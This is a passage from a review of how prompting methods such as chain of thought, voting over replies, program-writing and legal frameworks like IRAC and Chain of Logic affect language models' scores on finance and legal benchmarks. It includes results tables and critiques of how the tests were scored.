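Later papers often quote Chen and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 and Codex on FinQA. Codex is OpenAI's code-writing model, the same code-davinci-002 used in the 2022 self-consistency results.

| Model and prompt | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, answers only | 14.4% | 29.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3, chain of thought | 26.1% | 37.4% | 42.5% |
| Codex, answers only | 25.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
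| Codex, chain of thought | 40.4% | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Codex, chain of thought, vote over 40 replies | 44.4% | 47.9% | 63.2% |
| Codex, program | 64.5% | 64.6% | 69.0% |
| Codex, program, vote over 40 replies | 68.1% | 67.3% | 70.2% |

Every prompt in this table contained examples, so the chain-of-thought gains on FinQA, 11.7 points for GPT-3 and 14.8 for Codex, are over few-shot prompts whose examples gave only the answers. Khatuya and colleagues reprint the same scores but describe those without chain-of-thought as zero-shot. The original table lists them under few-shot prompts, and its GPT-3 score on GSM8K without chain-of-thought, 15.6%, matches the answer-only few-shot result that Kojima and colleagues reported.

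Voting raised Codex's chain-of-thought score by 4.0 points on FinQA and by about 2 on each of the other two finance sets, compared with 14.9 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues attribute much of chain of thought's weakness on FinQA to arithmetic with large numbers, often in the millions. Voting cannot help if hardly any of the replies get the calculation right.

### Newer tests on company reports

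By 2025, the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning varied by model. Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025) tested three models on FinQA and TAT-QA in *One More Question is Enough*. Their University of Edinburgh team is separate from the groups that introduced self-consistency and plan-and-solve.

| Model and test | Direct answer | Zero-shot chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 47.2% | 52.0% | +4.8 |
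| Llama-3.1-8B, TAT-QA | 51.2% | 57.4% | +6.2 |
| GPT-3.5, FinQA | 28.4% | 16.8% | −11.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TAT-QA | 47.2% | 46.8% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o, FinQA | 58.2% | 53.1% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o, TAT-QA | 59.1% | 58.6% | −0.5 |

Only the open-weight model improved. The GPT-3.5 results on FinQA look unreliable, because Khatuya and colleagues report 48.6% for the same model on the FinQA test set, 20 points above its direct-answer score here. Adding example questions didn't help on average either. Few-shot prompts and direct answers both averaged 48.6% over the six rows.

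Errors in the tests also distort these comparisons. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, checked 795 test questions from a set derived from FinQA. They corrected 55 answers and reworded 58 ambiguous questions, together 14% of the total. They also told the models which units, signs and decimal places to use, and marked the answers more strictly. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 61.8% to 85.4%, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.9% to 87.4%, which put R1 ahead.

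Changing 14% of the questions can add at most 14 points to a score, so much of the rise must have come from the clearer format instructions. Scores on the original FinQA therefore depend partly on whether a model guesses the expected format.

### Writing a program instead

For the revenue question, a model could write

(2.5 + 2.7 + 2.4 + 1.7) / (1.7 + 2.4 + 2.1 + 1.3) − 1

as a line of Python, and the computer would return 0.24. Researchers call this program-of-thought prompting. It competes with all five methods because each of them leaves the arithmetic to the language model, which has to produce every digit as text. On FinQA, one program from Codex scored 20 points higher than a vote over 40 replies written in words, at a small fraction of the cost.

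A program can also set out the reasoning in steps with named quantities. Chen and colleagues removed these features to test how much they mattered. Codex's FinQA score fell from 64.5% to 61.6% when variables had names such as a and b instead of meaningful ones, and to 58.9% when the model had to write the whole calculation as one equation. The single equation still scored 18 points above chain of thought in words, so most of the advantage on FinQA came from having an interpreter do the arithmetic. On GSM8K, the single equation scored 45.8%, far below the 63.1% of chain of thought, in line with Wei and colleagues' earlier test of equations.

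*Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies. The models had to find 14 standard indicators, such as gross margin, in each company's main financial statements.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 20.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 48.9% |
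| Qwen3-235B | 45.6% | 59.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 67.6% | 72.6% |

With the program method in this table, the model first lists the figures and formulas it needs, then writes the code, and gets up to three rounds to repair it if it fails. The chain-of-thought prompt has no repair rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the code.

The gains were largest on indicators that draw on two statements. Return on equity, for example, divides the year's profit, from the income statement, by the average of the opening and closing equity, from the balance sheet. Across all indicators of this type, Qwen3-235B scored 6.9% with direct answers, 29.3% with chain of thought and 42.7% with programs. When the task was only to copy a figure, operating cash flow, programs lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 92.6% with chain of thought to 68.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 88.4% to 66.3%. The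 two larger models lost little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a direct or chain-of-thought prompt for simple look-ups and a program only for the harder questions.

Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 models, but they did not include a direct-answer baseline. On 238 hard questions, which need long calculations, programs beat chain of thought by 21.0 points for Llama-3.3-70B (71.4% against 50.4%) and by 18.0 for GPT-4o (83.6% against 65.6%). On 1,000 easy questions, the same two models gained only 1.5 and 1.3 points from using programs.

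Reasoning models gained less from writing programs. DeepSeek-R1 improved by 2.1 points on the hard questions, and QwQ-32B, an early open-weight reasoning model, did worse with programs at every level of difficulty. Writing programs also took fewer tokens. On the hard questions, GPT-4o used about 54,000 tokens with programs and 173,000 with chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 needed 742,000 tokens of chain of thought to reach about the same accuracy as GPT-4o with programs.

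Combining the two approaches can also raise scores. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned that reasoning into a program, the pair scored 87.8% on the hard questions, compared with 83.2% for R1's chain of thought alone. Model-written programs need to run in isolation from other systems, since a faulty or malicious one could delete files.

### Four prompts on CFA-style questions

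*FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) compared four zero-shot prompts on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the CFA style. The plain prompt gives the question without asking for reasoning. The second asks the model to reason step by step, and the third also tells it to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The expert prompt adds diagrams, written as text, of how an analyst would work through each type of problem. An AI research tool gathered the material for the diagrams, and people with finance training checked it, which took about two hours of expert work per subject.

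| Model | Plain | Step by step | Tagged | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not instruction-tuned | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, not instruction-tuned | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
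| Fin-R1 (7B), finance-tuned | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DianJin-R1 (7B), finance-tuned | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Fin-o1 (8B), finance-tuned | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

The ordinary step-by-step prompt scored highest with every general instruction-tuned model, but it beat the expert prompt by only 1 to 2 points, a gap that could be chance on a test of this size. Gemma's gain of 25 points is far larger than the others, and its score with the plain prompt is low for a model of its size, so that prompt may have suited it badly. According to the article's text, the step-by-step prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 1.46 points, but the results table shows a gain of 6.01.

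Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its plain score by 14 points, and no prompt then changed the result by more than 1 point. Among the three finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 gained about 9 to 10 points from any request for reasoning, Fin-o1 lost a little from each, and DianJin-R1 lost 10.7 from the step-by-step request but gained 1.4 from the expert prompt. Finance training also doesn't guarantee a higher score. On computer-generated finance problems in *FINCHAIN* by Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), Fin-R1 and Fin-o1 both scored 52.8%, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.4%.

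The expert content of the diagrams seems to have mattered little. Nitarach and colleagues also used each subject's diagram alone for the whole test, so the economics diagram accompanied questions about bonds or derivatives. The version of Qwen3-8B without instruction tuning scored between 78.9% and 80.7% with each of the nine diagrams, and 78.5% with the tags alone. If the model had been following the expert's method, a diagram for the wrong subject should have lowered its score more.

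The expert prompt shortened that model's replies from an average of 3,420 tokens with the tagged prompt to 380, which makes the model much cheaper to run at about the same accuracy, though the longer input offsets part of the saving. The DianJin-R1 results show the risk of using the expert prompt without a trial. The model scored 79.8% with all the diagrams together, but only 55.5% to 71.8% with single diagrams, well below its plain score.

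### The final CFA exam

Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, gave 23 models a mock Level III exam with 60 multiple-choice and 43 essay questions. The open-weight models were DeepSeek-R1 and four Llama models. Each model answered with a zero-shot prompt for a direct answer, with chain of thought sampled three or five times, and with Self-Discover. In Self-Discover, the model chooses the kinds of reasoning a problem needs, adapts them to that problem, and applies them.

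| Prompt | Multiple choice | Cost (US dollars) | Essays | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 61.8% | 0.26 | 57.4% | 0.39 |
| Self-Discover | 68.6% | 0.69 | 46.3% | 0.70 |
| Chain of thought, 3 samples | 69.1% | 1.70 | 60.4% | 2.09 |
| Chain of thought, 5 samples | 69.6% | 2.84 | 61.0% | 3.39 |

All figures here are averages over the models. Voting over five chain-of-thought samples gained 7.8 points over the zero-shot prompt on multiple choice, or about five questions out of 60, at 11 times the cost. Going from three samples to five added half a point and raised the cost by two-thirds. The study did not test chain of thought with a single sample, so its results don't separate the effect of voting from that of the reasoning. Self-Discover came within a point of the five-way vote at a quarter of its cost, which suggests that one reply is enough for most of the gain.

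Shetty and colleagues used ordinary voting only for the multiple-choice questions. For the essays, each model rated its own three or five attempts from 0 to 10 and submitted the highest-rated one. This works only if a model can tell its better essays from its worse ones, and it may rate a confident mistake highly every time. Choosing from five essays scored only 0.6 points higher than choosing from three.

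Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the essays in the table. A certified CFA grader marked all 989 essays from the three-sample prompt and none from the other prompts. The two graders agreed exactly on 70% of the answers, but the CFA grader's scores were 5.6 points higher on average. The 3-point advantage of three samples over the zero-shot prompt is smaller than this gap, so it is weak evidence for sampling. The 11-point loss with Self-Discover is larger than the gap, so it is stronger evidence that the method hurts essay scores.

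The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 79.1% overall, against an estimated pass mark of 63 to 65%. DeepSeek-R1 passed with 67.4%. Both totals combine the model's results from its best prompt for the multiple-choice half and its best prompt for the essays. These prompts were chosen using the same questions the models were scored on, so the totals somewhat overstate performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its best multiple-choice score, 76.7%, with either the zero-shot prompt or Self-Discover. As with the science questions, a model that reasons by default gained little from a more elaborate prompt.

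### Planning and recalling the formula

Nitarach and colleagues classify plan-and-solve as a form of free-form chain of thought, but they tested free-form chain of thought with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. The closest test of planning on company reports is a baseline in the Edinburgh study that prompts the model to split the question into smaller ones. It averaged 52.1%, against 48.6% for direct answers. The whole difference came from GPT-3.5 on FinQA, where the direct score looks unreliable. Across the other five pairs of model and dataset, the two prompts averaged 52.5% and 52.6%.

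Wang and colleagues got better results by training Llama-3.1-8B to write helpful sub-questions. It learned to write only 1.2 on average, and adding them to the prompt raised the average score to 57.1%. GPT-4o, without such training, wrote 7.3 sub-questions per problem, and prompts with those averaged 51.0%. Long plans may distract a model from the one step it would otherwise miss. However, the trained helper had learned from FinQA's own training questions, and on TAT-QA Llama did better with plain chain of thought (57.4%) than with the helper (54.9%). The helper also lowered the average score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on four finance tests from 67.9% to 59.1%.

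The finance-course questions in *Re-TASK*, described earlier, are one of the few finance tests of step-back prompting. Tang and colleagues tested the related idea of looking up the formula instead of having the model recall it. They built a library of more than 3,000 financial formulas, written as short Python functions, and had a search program add the three most relevant ones to the prompt. On the hard questions, this raised the score of GPT-4o's programs from 83.2% to 90.8% and that of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought from 83.2% to 85.3%. Adding ten passages from the encyclopedia articles behind those formulas lowered both scores slightly.

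A bank's own formula sheet would probably bring a smaller improvement. Tang and colleagues generated 908 of the test's 2,238 questions using functions from the same library, so the search could sometimes return the exact function a question came from.

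## How do the methods compare on legal questions?

In March 2026, Vaddi found that asking small models to reason step by step raised their average accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on contract clauses and lowered it by 16.0 on court precedents. Part of both changes probably comes from how the scoring program read the replies. Prompts modelled on how lawyers set out an argument have changed open-weight models' scores by only a few points in most tests, sometimes downwards. Small models often lack the relevant law, which an instruction to reason can't supply.

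### Nine models on three legal tests

Vaddi tested two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and seven open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (counting only active parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model). Vaddi ran all nine on the three tests described earlier. ContractNLI covers contract clauses, and guessing scores 33%. In CaseHOLD, models pick the right court holding from five, and guessing scores 20%. In ECtHR, models list the human rights articles that a state violated, and only the exact list counts as correct.

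Each score below is an average over the nine models and three random samples of questions. Each sample had 500 questions for the first two tests and 225 for ECtHR. The few-shot prompt had three examples, and the retrieval prompt added three passages that a keyword search found in the test's training data.

| Prompt | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.0% | 53.7% | 4.9% |
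| Answer-only few-shot | 60.8% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 65.5% | 37.7% | 1.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 62.7% | 45.6% | 3.1% |

The ECtHR scores are too low to rank the methods, and only one combination of model and prompt (Claude 3.5 Haiku with examples) got more than 10% of the cases right. On the other two tests, answer-only examples were the steadiest choice, raising the average score by 3.8 points on contracts and lowering it by half a point on precedents. The effects varied widely between models, however. The next table gives each model's direct score and the change, in points, with each prompt.

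| Model | ContractNLI, direct | Chain of thought | Few-shot | CaseHOLD, direct | Chain of thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1% | +1.0 | +3.0 | 68.1% | −18.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.9% | +1.7 | +0.8 | 69.2% | −31.9 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | −1.6 | +0.3 | 60.6% | −26.4 | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.7% | +14.2 | −3.9 | 34.3% | +19.4 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | +2.3 | +4.0 | 64.9% | −37.2 | 0.0 |
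| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | −9.7 | −3.3 | 61.8% | −8.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 60.5% | +8.2 | +11.4 | 46.4% | −20.3 | +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3% | +15.9 | +14.8 | 57.7% | −20.6 | −9.5 |
| Nemotron-9B | 10.1% | +44.3 | +7.4 | 20.3% | −0.2 | −0.4 |

More than half of the average gain on contracts comes from Nemotron. The other eight models gained 4.0 points on average from chain of thought. Vaddi reports Nemotron's gain as 43.8 points, from one of the three samples, and attributes it mainly to replies that the scoring program could not read. Across all five prompts, 29.8% of Nemotron's ContractNLI replies contained no recognisable answer. The share must have been much higher with direct prompting, because Nemotron scored 10.1% and guessing would score 33%. If its readable answers were no better than guesses, about 70% of its direct replies were unreadable. In that case, chain of thought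 did little more than get the model to state an answer. Nemotron's 54.4% with chain of thought was still below the direct scores of seven of the other models.

The models that already did well on contracts gained little. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-7B improved by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse. All of these gains may understate the effect of reasoning, because the direct prompt allowed 128 tokens, enough for a model to reason briefly before it answered. Many models did so in the tests by Ariel and colleagues.

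The effect of answer-only examples also varied by model. They raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by 14.8 points on contracts and lowered it by 9.5 on precedents. Among the five open-weight models with direct scores above 60% on contracts, Gemma gained 11 points on both tests, while the other four changed by about 4 points or less on either test.

### Did reasoning hurt, or did the program misread the answer?

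Vaddi attributes the loss on CaseHOLD to most models losing track of the multiple-choice format while they reason. Another possible cause is the scoring. Chain-of-thought replies were limited to 512 tokens, and the program recorded the first valid answer in each reply. A reply that discusses the candidate holdings in order mentions A before it reaches a conclusion, so the program could record A whatever the model chose. The program would also record a letter for a reply that hit the limit while still discussing the options.

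The share of unreadable replies on CaseHOLD fits this account. It was at most 0.6% for every model, including the most long-winded, even though a reply that stops before its conclusion has no answer to read. The account is still an inference, because Vaddi did not rescore the replies under another rule. The medical test of MedGemma-4B described earlier also had a tight length limit and a first-letter rule, and one of its printed replies shows the error.

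A rough calculation shows how much misreading would be needed. Suppose that reasoning changed nothing, and that each misread reply had a one-in-five chance of matching the correct letter. If d is the direct score, c the chain-of-thought score and m the share of misread replies, then

c = (1 − m)d + 0.2m, so m = (d − c) / (d − 0.2)

For Llama-3.1-8B, m is 0.083/0.418, or 20%, which is plausible. It is 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 65% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 83% would mean that nearly every Qwen2.5-7B reply named a wrong letter before its conclusion or never reached one, so some of that model's loss is probably real.

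Under the same reply limit and answer-reading rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.4 points on CaseHOLD with chain of thought. Its direct score of 34.3% is suspiciously low for a model that reached 79.9% on contracts with chain of thought, so the rule may have misread its direct answers. Qwen3-8B also improved with chain of thought on a Chinese bar examination, which is evidence against the method being generally weak on multiple-choice legal questions. To test whether reasoning helps on its own precedents, a team should allow a longer reply, ask for the answer on a marked last line, and read only that line.

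### Prompts built on legal method

Law students learn to write an analysis in four parts: the issue, the rule, its application to the facts, and the conclusion (IRAC). In one example, the issue is whether a guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities by an adult under guardianship. The rule is Article 9 of the Japanese Civil Code, under which a legal act by such an adult can be cancelled, except for the purchase of daily necessities.

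| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue | May the guardian cancel this purchase? |
| Rule | Article 9 allows cancellation, with an exception for daily necessities |
| Application | The purchase was of daily necessities, so the exception covers it |
| Conclusion | No |

A legal syllogism instead has three parts: the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the decision follows from the two. A syllogism prompt defines this form and tells the model to use it. IRAC and syllogism prompts both resemble the general methods. IRAC is in effect a plan that lawyers wrote in advance, whereas plan-and-solve has the model write one. Its second part asks for the rule before the solution, as step-back prompting does, but the rule must fit the particular case, including any exceptions. A model that recalled only the first half of Article 9 would reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning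 from that half was correct.

The Article 9 question comes from a competition in which a model receives one or more articles of the Japanese code and decides whether a statement about them is true. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four single-model prompts on open-weight models, using 264 questions from three years of the competition. The vote used only three samples, and the few-shot prompt included the six training questions most similar to the one being asked, with their answers.

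| Model | Question alone | IRAC | Answer-only few-shot | Vote over 3 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 83.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.7% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

IRAC changed no score by more than 1.2 points (about three questions), so it made no detectable difference. The prompt with examples had the least consistent effect, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 8.5, which weakens Vaddi's case for using examples by default. Voting scored at most 1.4 points higher than asking the question alone, but this is a weak test of voting because a temperature of 0.1 makes the samples nearly identical, leaving few errors for a vote to correct.

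*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study, reports that voting over five samples per question helped small models more than it helped GPT-5. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, and it tests reading and argument without requiring knowledge of law. On 1,037 questions, voting raised the small models' accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct answers wrong. It corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none wrong. On the questions GPT-5 missed, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Voting on science questions also failed to correct errors that every reply shared.

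### Chain of Logic

Many legal rules combine several conditions with "and" and "or". For example, an American court has authority over a defendant who lives in the state (A), or who has sufficient contacts with the state (B) and whose contacts gave rise to the claim (C). The rule is A or (B and C). A model can judge all three conditions correctly and still combine them wrongly.

Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, designed a prompt for such rules with one worked example, which applies a different rule from the one in the question. The model then copies six steps:

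1. It labels the rule, the facts and the issue.
2. It splits the rule into conditions and gives each a letter.
3. It writes the logical expression that connects them.
4. It turns each condition into a question and answers it with a reason.
5. It puts the answers into the expression.
6. It works out whether the expression is true.

In one test question, a repairman from Arizona who works in California, Oregon and Washington has a car crash in Oregon on his way to a job in Washington, and the other driver sues him in Oregon. With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-3.5 answered that the court had no authority because the crash had nothing to do with his business. With the six steps, it labeled A false and B and C true, which gave "false or (true and true)", so it answered that the court did have authority. The two answers differ over C, which a lawyer could argue either way. The six steps don't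 settle C, but they let a reader see that the disagreement is there.

The test covered three rules, with 1,800 questions on when a federal court may hear a dispute between citizens of different states and about 50 on each of the other two. Each rule counts equally toward the scores.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B (OpenOrca) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.3% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 60.8% |
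| IRAC, no example | 57.2% | 90.6% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| Legal syllogism, no example | 75.5% | 90.1% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| One example, answer only | 72.6% | 88.6% | 65.1% | 45.5% |
| One example, chain of thought | 70.1% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 46.4% |
| Chain of Logic | 87.0% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |

A single worked example with reasoning did worse than the question alone on all four models, by 1.3 to 14.4 points. This is the closest thing to a test of few-shot chain of thought in law, and it suggests that reasoning about one rule does not transfer easily to another. Prompts that only named a legal reasoning method could also lower scores. The IRAC instruction lowered GPT-3.5's score by 19.1 points, and the syllogism prompt lowered Llama-2-70B's by 15.8.

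Chain of Logic came first on every model, but on the two open-weight models it beat the best alternative by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The equal weighting obscures a better result for Mistral, which scored 72.4% on the 1,800 questions, 7.0 points higher than when prompted with the question alone. On GPT-3.5 the lead was 10.7 points overall, and it was largest on questions where the model had to add up claims to see whether they exceeded $75,000. On one set of these, Chain of Logic scored 36 points higher than prompting with the question alone. Part of the method's advantage on legal questions therefore comes from writing out arithmetic, which is already known to help.

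Servantez and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. Accuracy fell by 49.3 points without the questions about each condition and by 25.9 without the labels on the input. They attribute these figures to the 50 questions on a court's authority over a defendant, but each answer on that test is worth 2 points, so accuracy could not have fallen by 25.9. Most of the figures fit the 54 questions on loan agreements. Either way, the results come from one old model and about 50 questions.

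### An expert's order or the model's own

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, tested whether lawyers should dictate the order of the reasoning. Their dataset, MSLR, contains 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions from 2005 to 2024. Every prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning that ended in a finding on liability. The expert version also gave the order in which lawyers work through such cases:

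- how the inside information arose;
- who knew it;
- what they traded;
- what they gained illegally;
- which law applies;
- what the penalty is.

The first score in the table is a grade from DeepSeek-R1, which rated each analysis as complete (100 points), partly adequate (50) or poor (0). The second is the share of steps in an expert's record of the case that were matched by steps in the model's analysis.

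| Model | Grade, standard → expert order | Expert's steps matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Chinese | 29.6 → 60.4 | 46.8% → 53.9% |
| GLM4-9B | 52.4 → 70.9 | 50.8% → 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 → 65.4 | 56.8% → 57.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.1 → 79.7 | 53.5% → 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.5 → 57.7 | 61.3% → 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 → 68.1 | 65.7% → 62.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.7 → 59.9 | 65.7% → 55.5% |
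| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 → 62.7 | 65.8% → 58.6% |

The expert order doubled the grade of Llama3-8B-Chinese, did not change Qwen2.5-7B's, and lowered the grades of the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 by more than 30 points each. The baseline was a standard prompt that already asked for reasoning, not a direct answer, so these changes measure only the effect of the prescribed order. Lawyers who read the failed analyses found that the reasoning models, forced out of their usual approach, misapplied provisions and invented content to fill the steps.

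The grades are less reliable than the matched steps. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own analyses and gave them the highest score under the standard prompt. Legal experts agreed with 88% of the 380 grades they checked, but the grades changed much more than the share of matched steps did. For Llama3-8B-Chinese, the grade rose by 30.7 points and the share of matched steps rose by 7.2.

In a third prompt, Yu and colleagues told each model to construct its own line of reasoning from the facts and then follow it strictly. This is the same method as plan-and-solve, and they report that it beat the expert order on both measures. The plans varied, but together they covered the same seven legal elements that lawyers would look for. A model that can already analyse such cases apparently does better when it makes its own plan than when it follows one that doesn't suit it. Adding one worked example to the standard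 prompt improved results moderately.

*LexChain* (2025) reports the opposite result for a structured prompt tested on Chinese tort cases (claims for injury or damage). The prompt improved every model in the comparison, while training the same models on syllogistic reasoning made all of them worse. The benefit of a legal framework thus seems to depend on how closely it fits both the task and the model.

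### Supplying the law itself

IRAC tells a model to state the legal rule, which the model may not know. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 723 civil-law questions from China's national judicial examination. A question can have several correct options, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects all of them and no others. In the right-hand column, the prompt also contains the articles of the Civil Code that the official explanation cites.

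| Prompt | No articles | With the right articles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.5% | 31.1% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 29.2% | 34.7% |
| IRAC | 31.1% | 37.9% |
| Expert syllogism | not tested | 41.2% |

Reasoning prompts and the articles both improved scores, and their gains added up. Without the articles, chain of thought added 3.7 points and IRAC added 5.7. Supplying the articles added another 5.5 to 6.8. The expert syllogism prompt has the model write down the controlling rules and how they relate, then the facts without legal conclusions, and finally a judgment on each option. It also contains eleven specific instructions, such as not to read "does not affect the validity of" as a ground for invalidity, which lawyers refined by studying the model's errors. If those errors came from the test questions, the last row overstates how well the prompt would do on new questions.

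The articles can come from a search system instead of an answer key. The expert prompt scored 40.5% with a system that uses a map of the Civil Code, which legal experts built over seven months. That was five fewer correct answers than with the official articles. Vaddi's retrieval prompts, which lowered CaseHOLD scores by about 8 points, supplied similar passages from the training data rather than the governing rule.

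Chain of thought lowered the score on a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct sets, from 53.8 for direct answers to 47.3. So the model found more complete sets but did worse on the rest, which exact scoring does not show. Replies without a readable answer score zero on the partial-credit measure, which may account for some of the drop.

Calais, Santos and colleagues separated knowledge from method more sharply in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They gave 17 models 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar examination and added help in stages: the relevant facts, the issue, the name of the law, its content, its application to the case, and the conclusion. The help came from law professors' published explanations of each question, so the study tested what the models lacked, not a prompt that a lawyer could use on a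 new case.

Adding the facts, the issue and the name of the law to the prompt had little effect on the smaller models' accuracy, but adding the rule and its application raised it sharply. In one question, for example, two brothers rent out a house under a contract that makes the tenant pay all taxes, and the city sues the brothers for unpaid property tax. A model that doesn't know that private contracts cannot shift a tax debt in this way will reason carefully from the contract to the wrong conclusion that the tenant owes the tax.

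Models sometimes answered incorrectly even with full help. Gemma-3-4B answered 45% of the questions correctly alone and 82% when given everything, including the conclusion, so in nearly a fifth of cases it could not match a stated conclusion to an option. Some models also got questions wrong that they had answered correctly with less help. Counting only questions that a model got right at every stage lowered the scores of mid-sized models by up to 30 points. Calais and colleagues repeated the test with a majority vote over three runs, each with the options in a different order, and most of this instability remained.

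### Written analysis

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* compared the three prompts described earlier on free-expression cases under Article 10. GPT-5.4, a closed reasoning model, analyzed 22 recent cases, and three senior law students and three language models graded its analyses.

| Prompt | Completeness of the steps, out of 5 (students) | Verdicts that match the Court's |
|---|---|---|
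| No strategy | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |

The expert's steps produced the fullest analysis but no better verdicts. The gap between scores of 82% and 77% is one case, and a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. Complete analyses were no more likely to match the Court's verdict than incomplete ones. GPT-5.4 applied the four-step test without instruction, and the students rated it as leaving out a step only about 4% of the time, so the prompt mainly made its analysis more thorough.

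The remaining faults were matters of judgment. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, then went on to the next question. A court would have to decide whether the interference was lawful, and would stop there if it was not, because an unlawful interference is a violation. The model also missed the Court's reason for accepting the restriction, which was that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages.

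The three language models that graded the analyses agreed with each other more than with the students. Their completeness scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average scores, although they ranked the three prompts in the same order. This is a reason for caution about the MSLR grades, which also came from a language model.

Yu, Huang and Shao (2025), *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, found larger gains. They gave four commercial chatbots six essay questions on Taiwanese family and inheritance law and led each one through a series of smaller questions. A legal expert confirmed or corrected the chatbot's answer at every step before it wrote the essay. A professor and a student, who did not know which prompt had produced which essay, scored the guided essays 1.6 to 2.7 points higher out of 10. The gain reflects the expert's corrections as well as the step-by-step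 method, so a lawyer working alone with the prompt should expect a smaller one.

Longer reasoning doesn't replace that check, because a long analysis isn't a sign of a sound one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) had reasoning models compare court cases and decide which differences mattered. On the task that combined all the steps, the models scored between 11.5% and 34.0%, and they consistently used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Hard questions may take longer and go wrong more often, so the result doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the errors.

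## Why does written reasoning help on some tasks and not on others?

Written reasoning helps most when an answer takes several steps, each using the result of the one before. Arithmetic therefore gains a great deal, while tasks outside mathematics and logic gained only 0.7 points on average in a 2024 review of published results. Reasoning can also help a model recall a fact that it has learned but can't produce immediately. It can't supply a fact or rule that the model never learned. On some tasks, such as matching faces, it lowers accuracy.

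Researchers have offered four explanations for why written reasoning helps. The steps may carry out a calculation, split a problem into parts, bring relevant knowledge into the text, or put the answer in a form that the test program can read. All four can be true at once, and their importance varies by task.

### Where the gains fall

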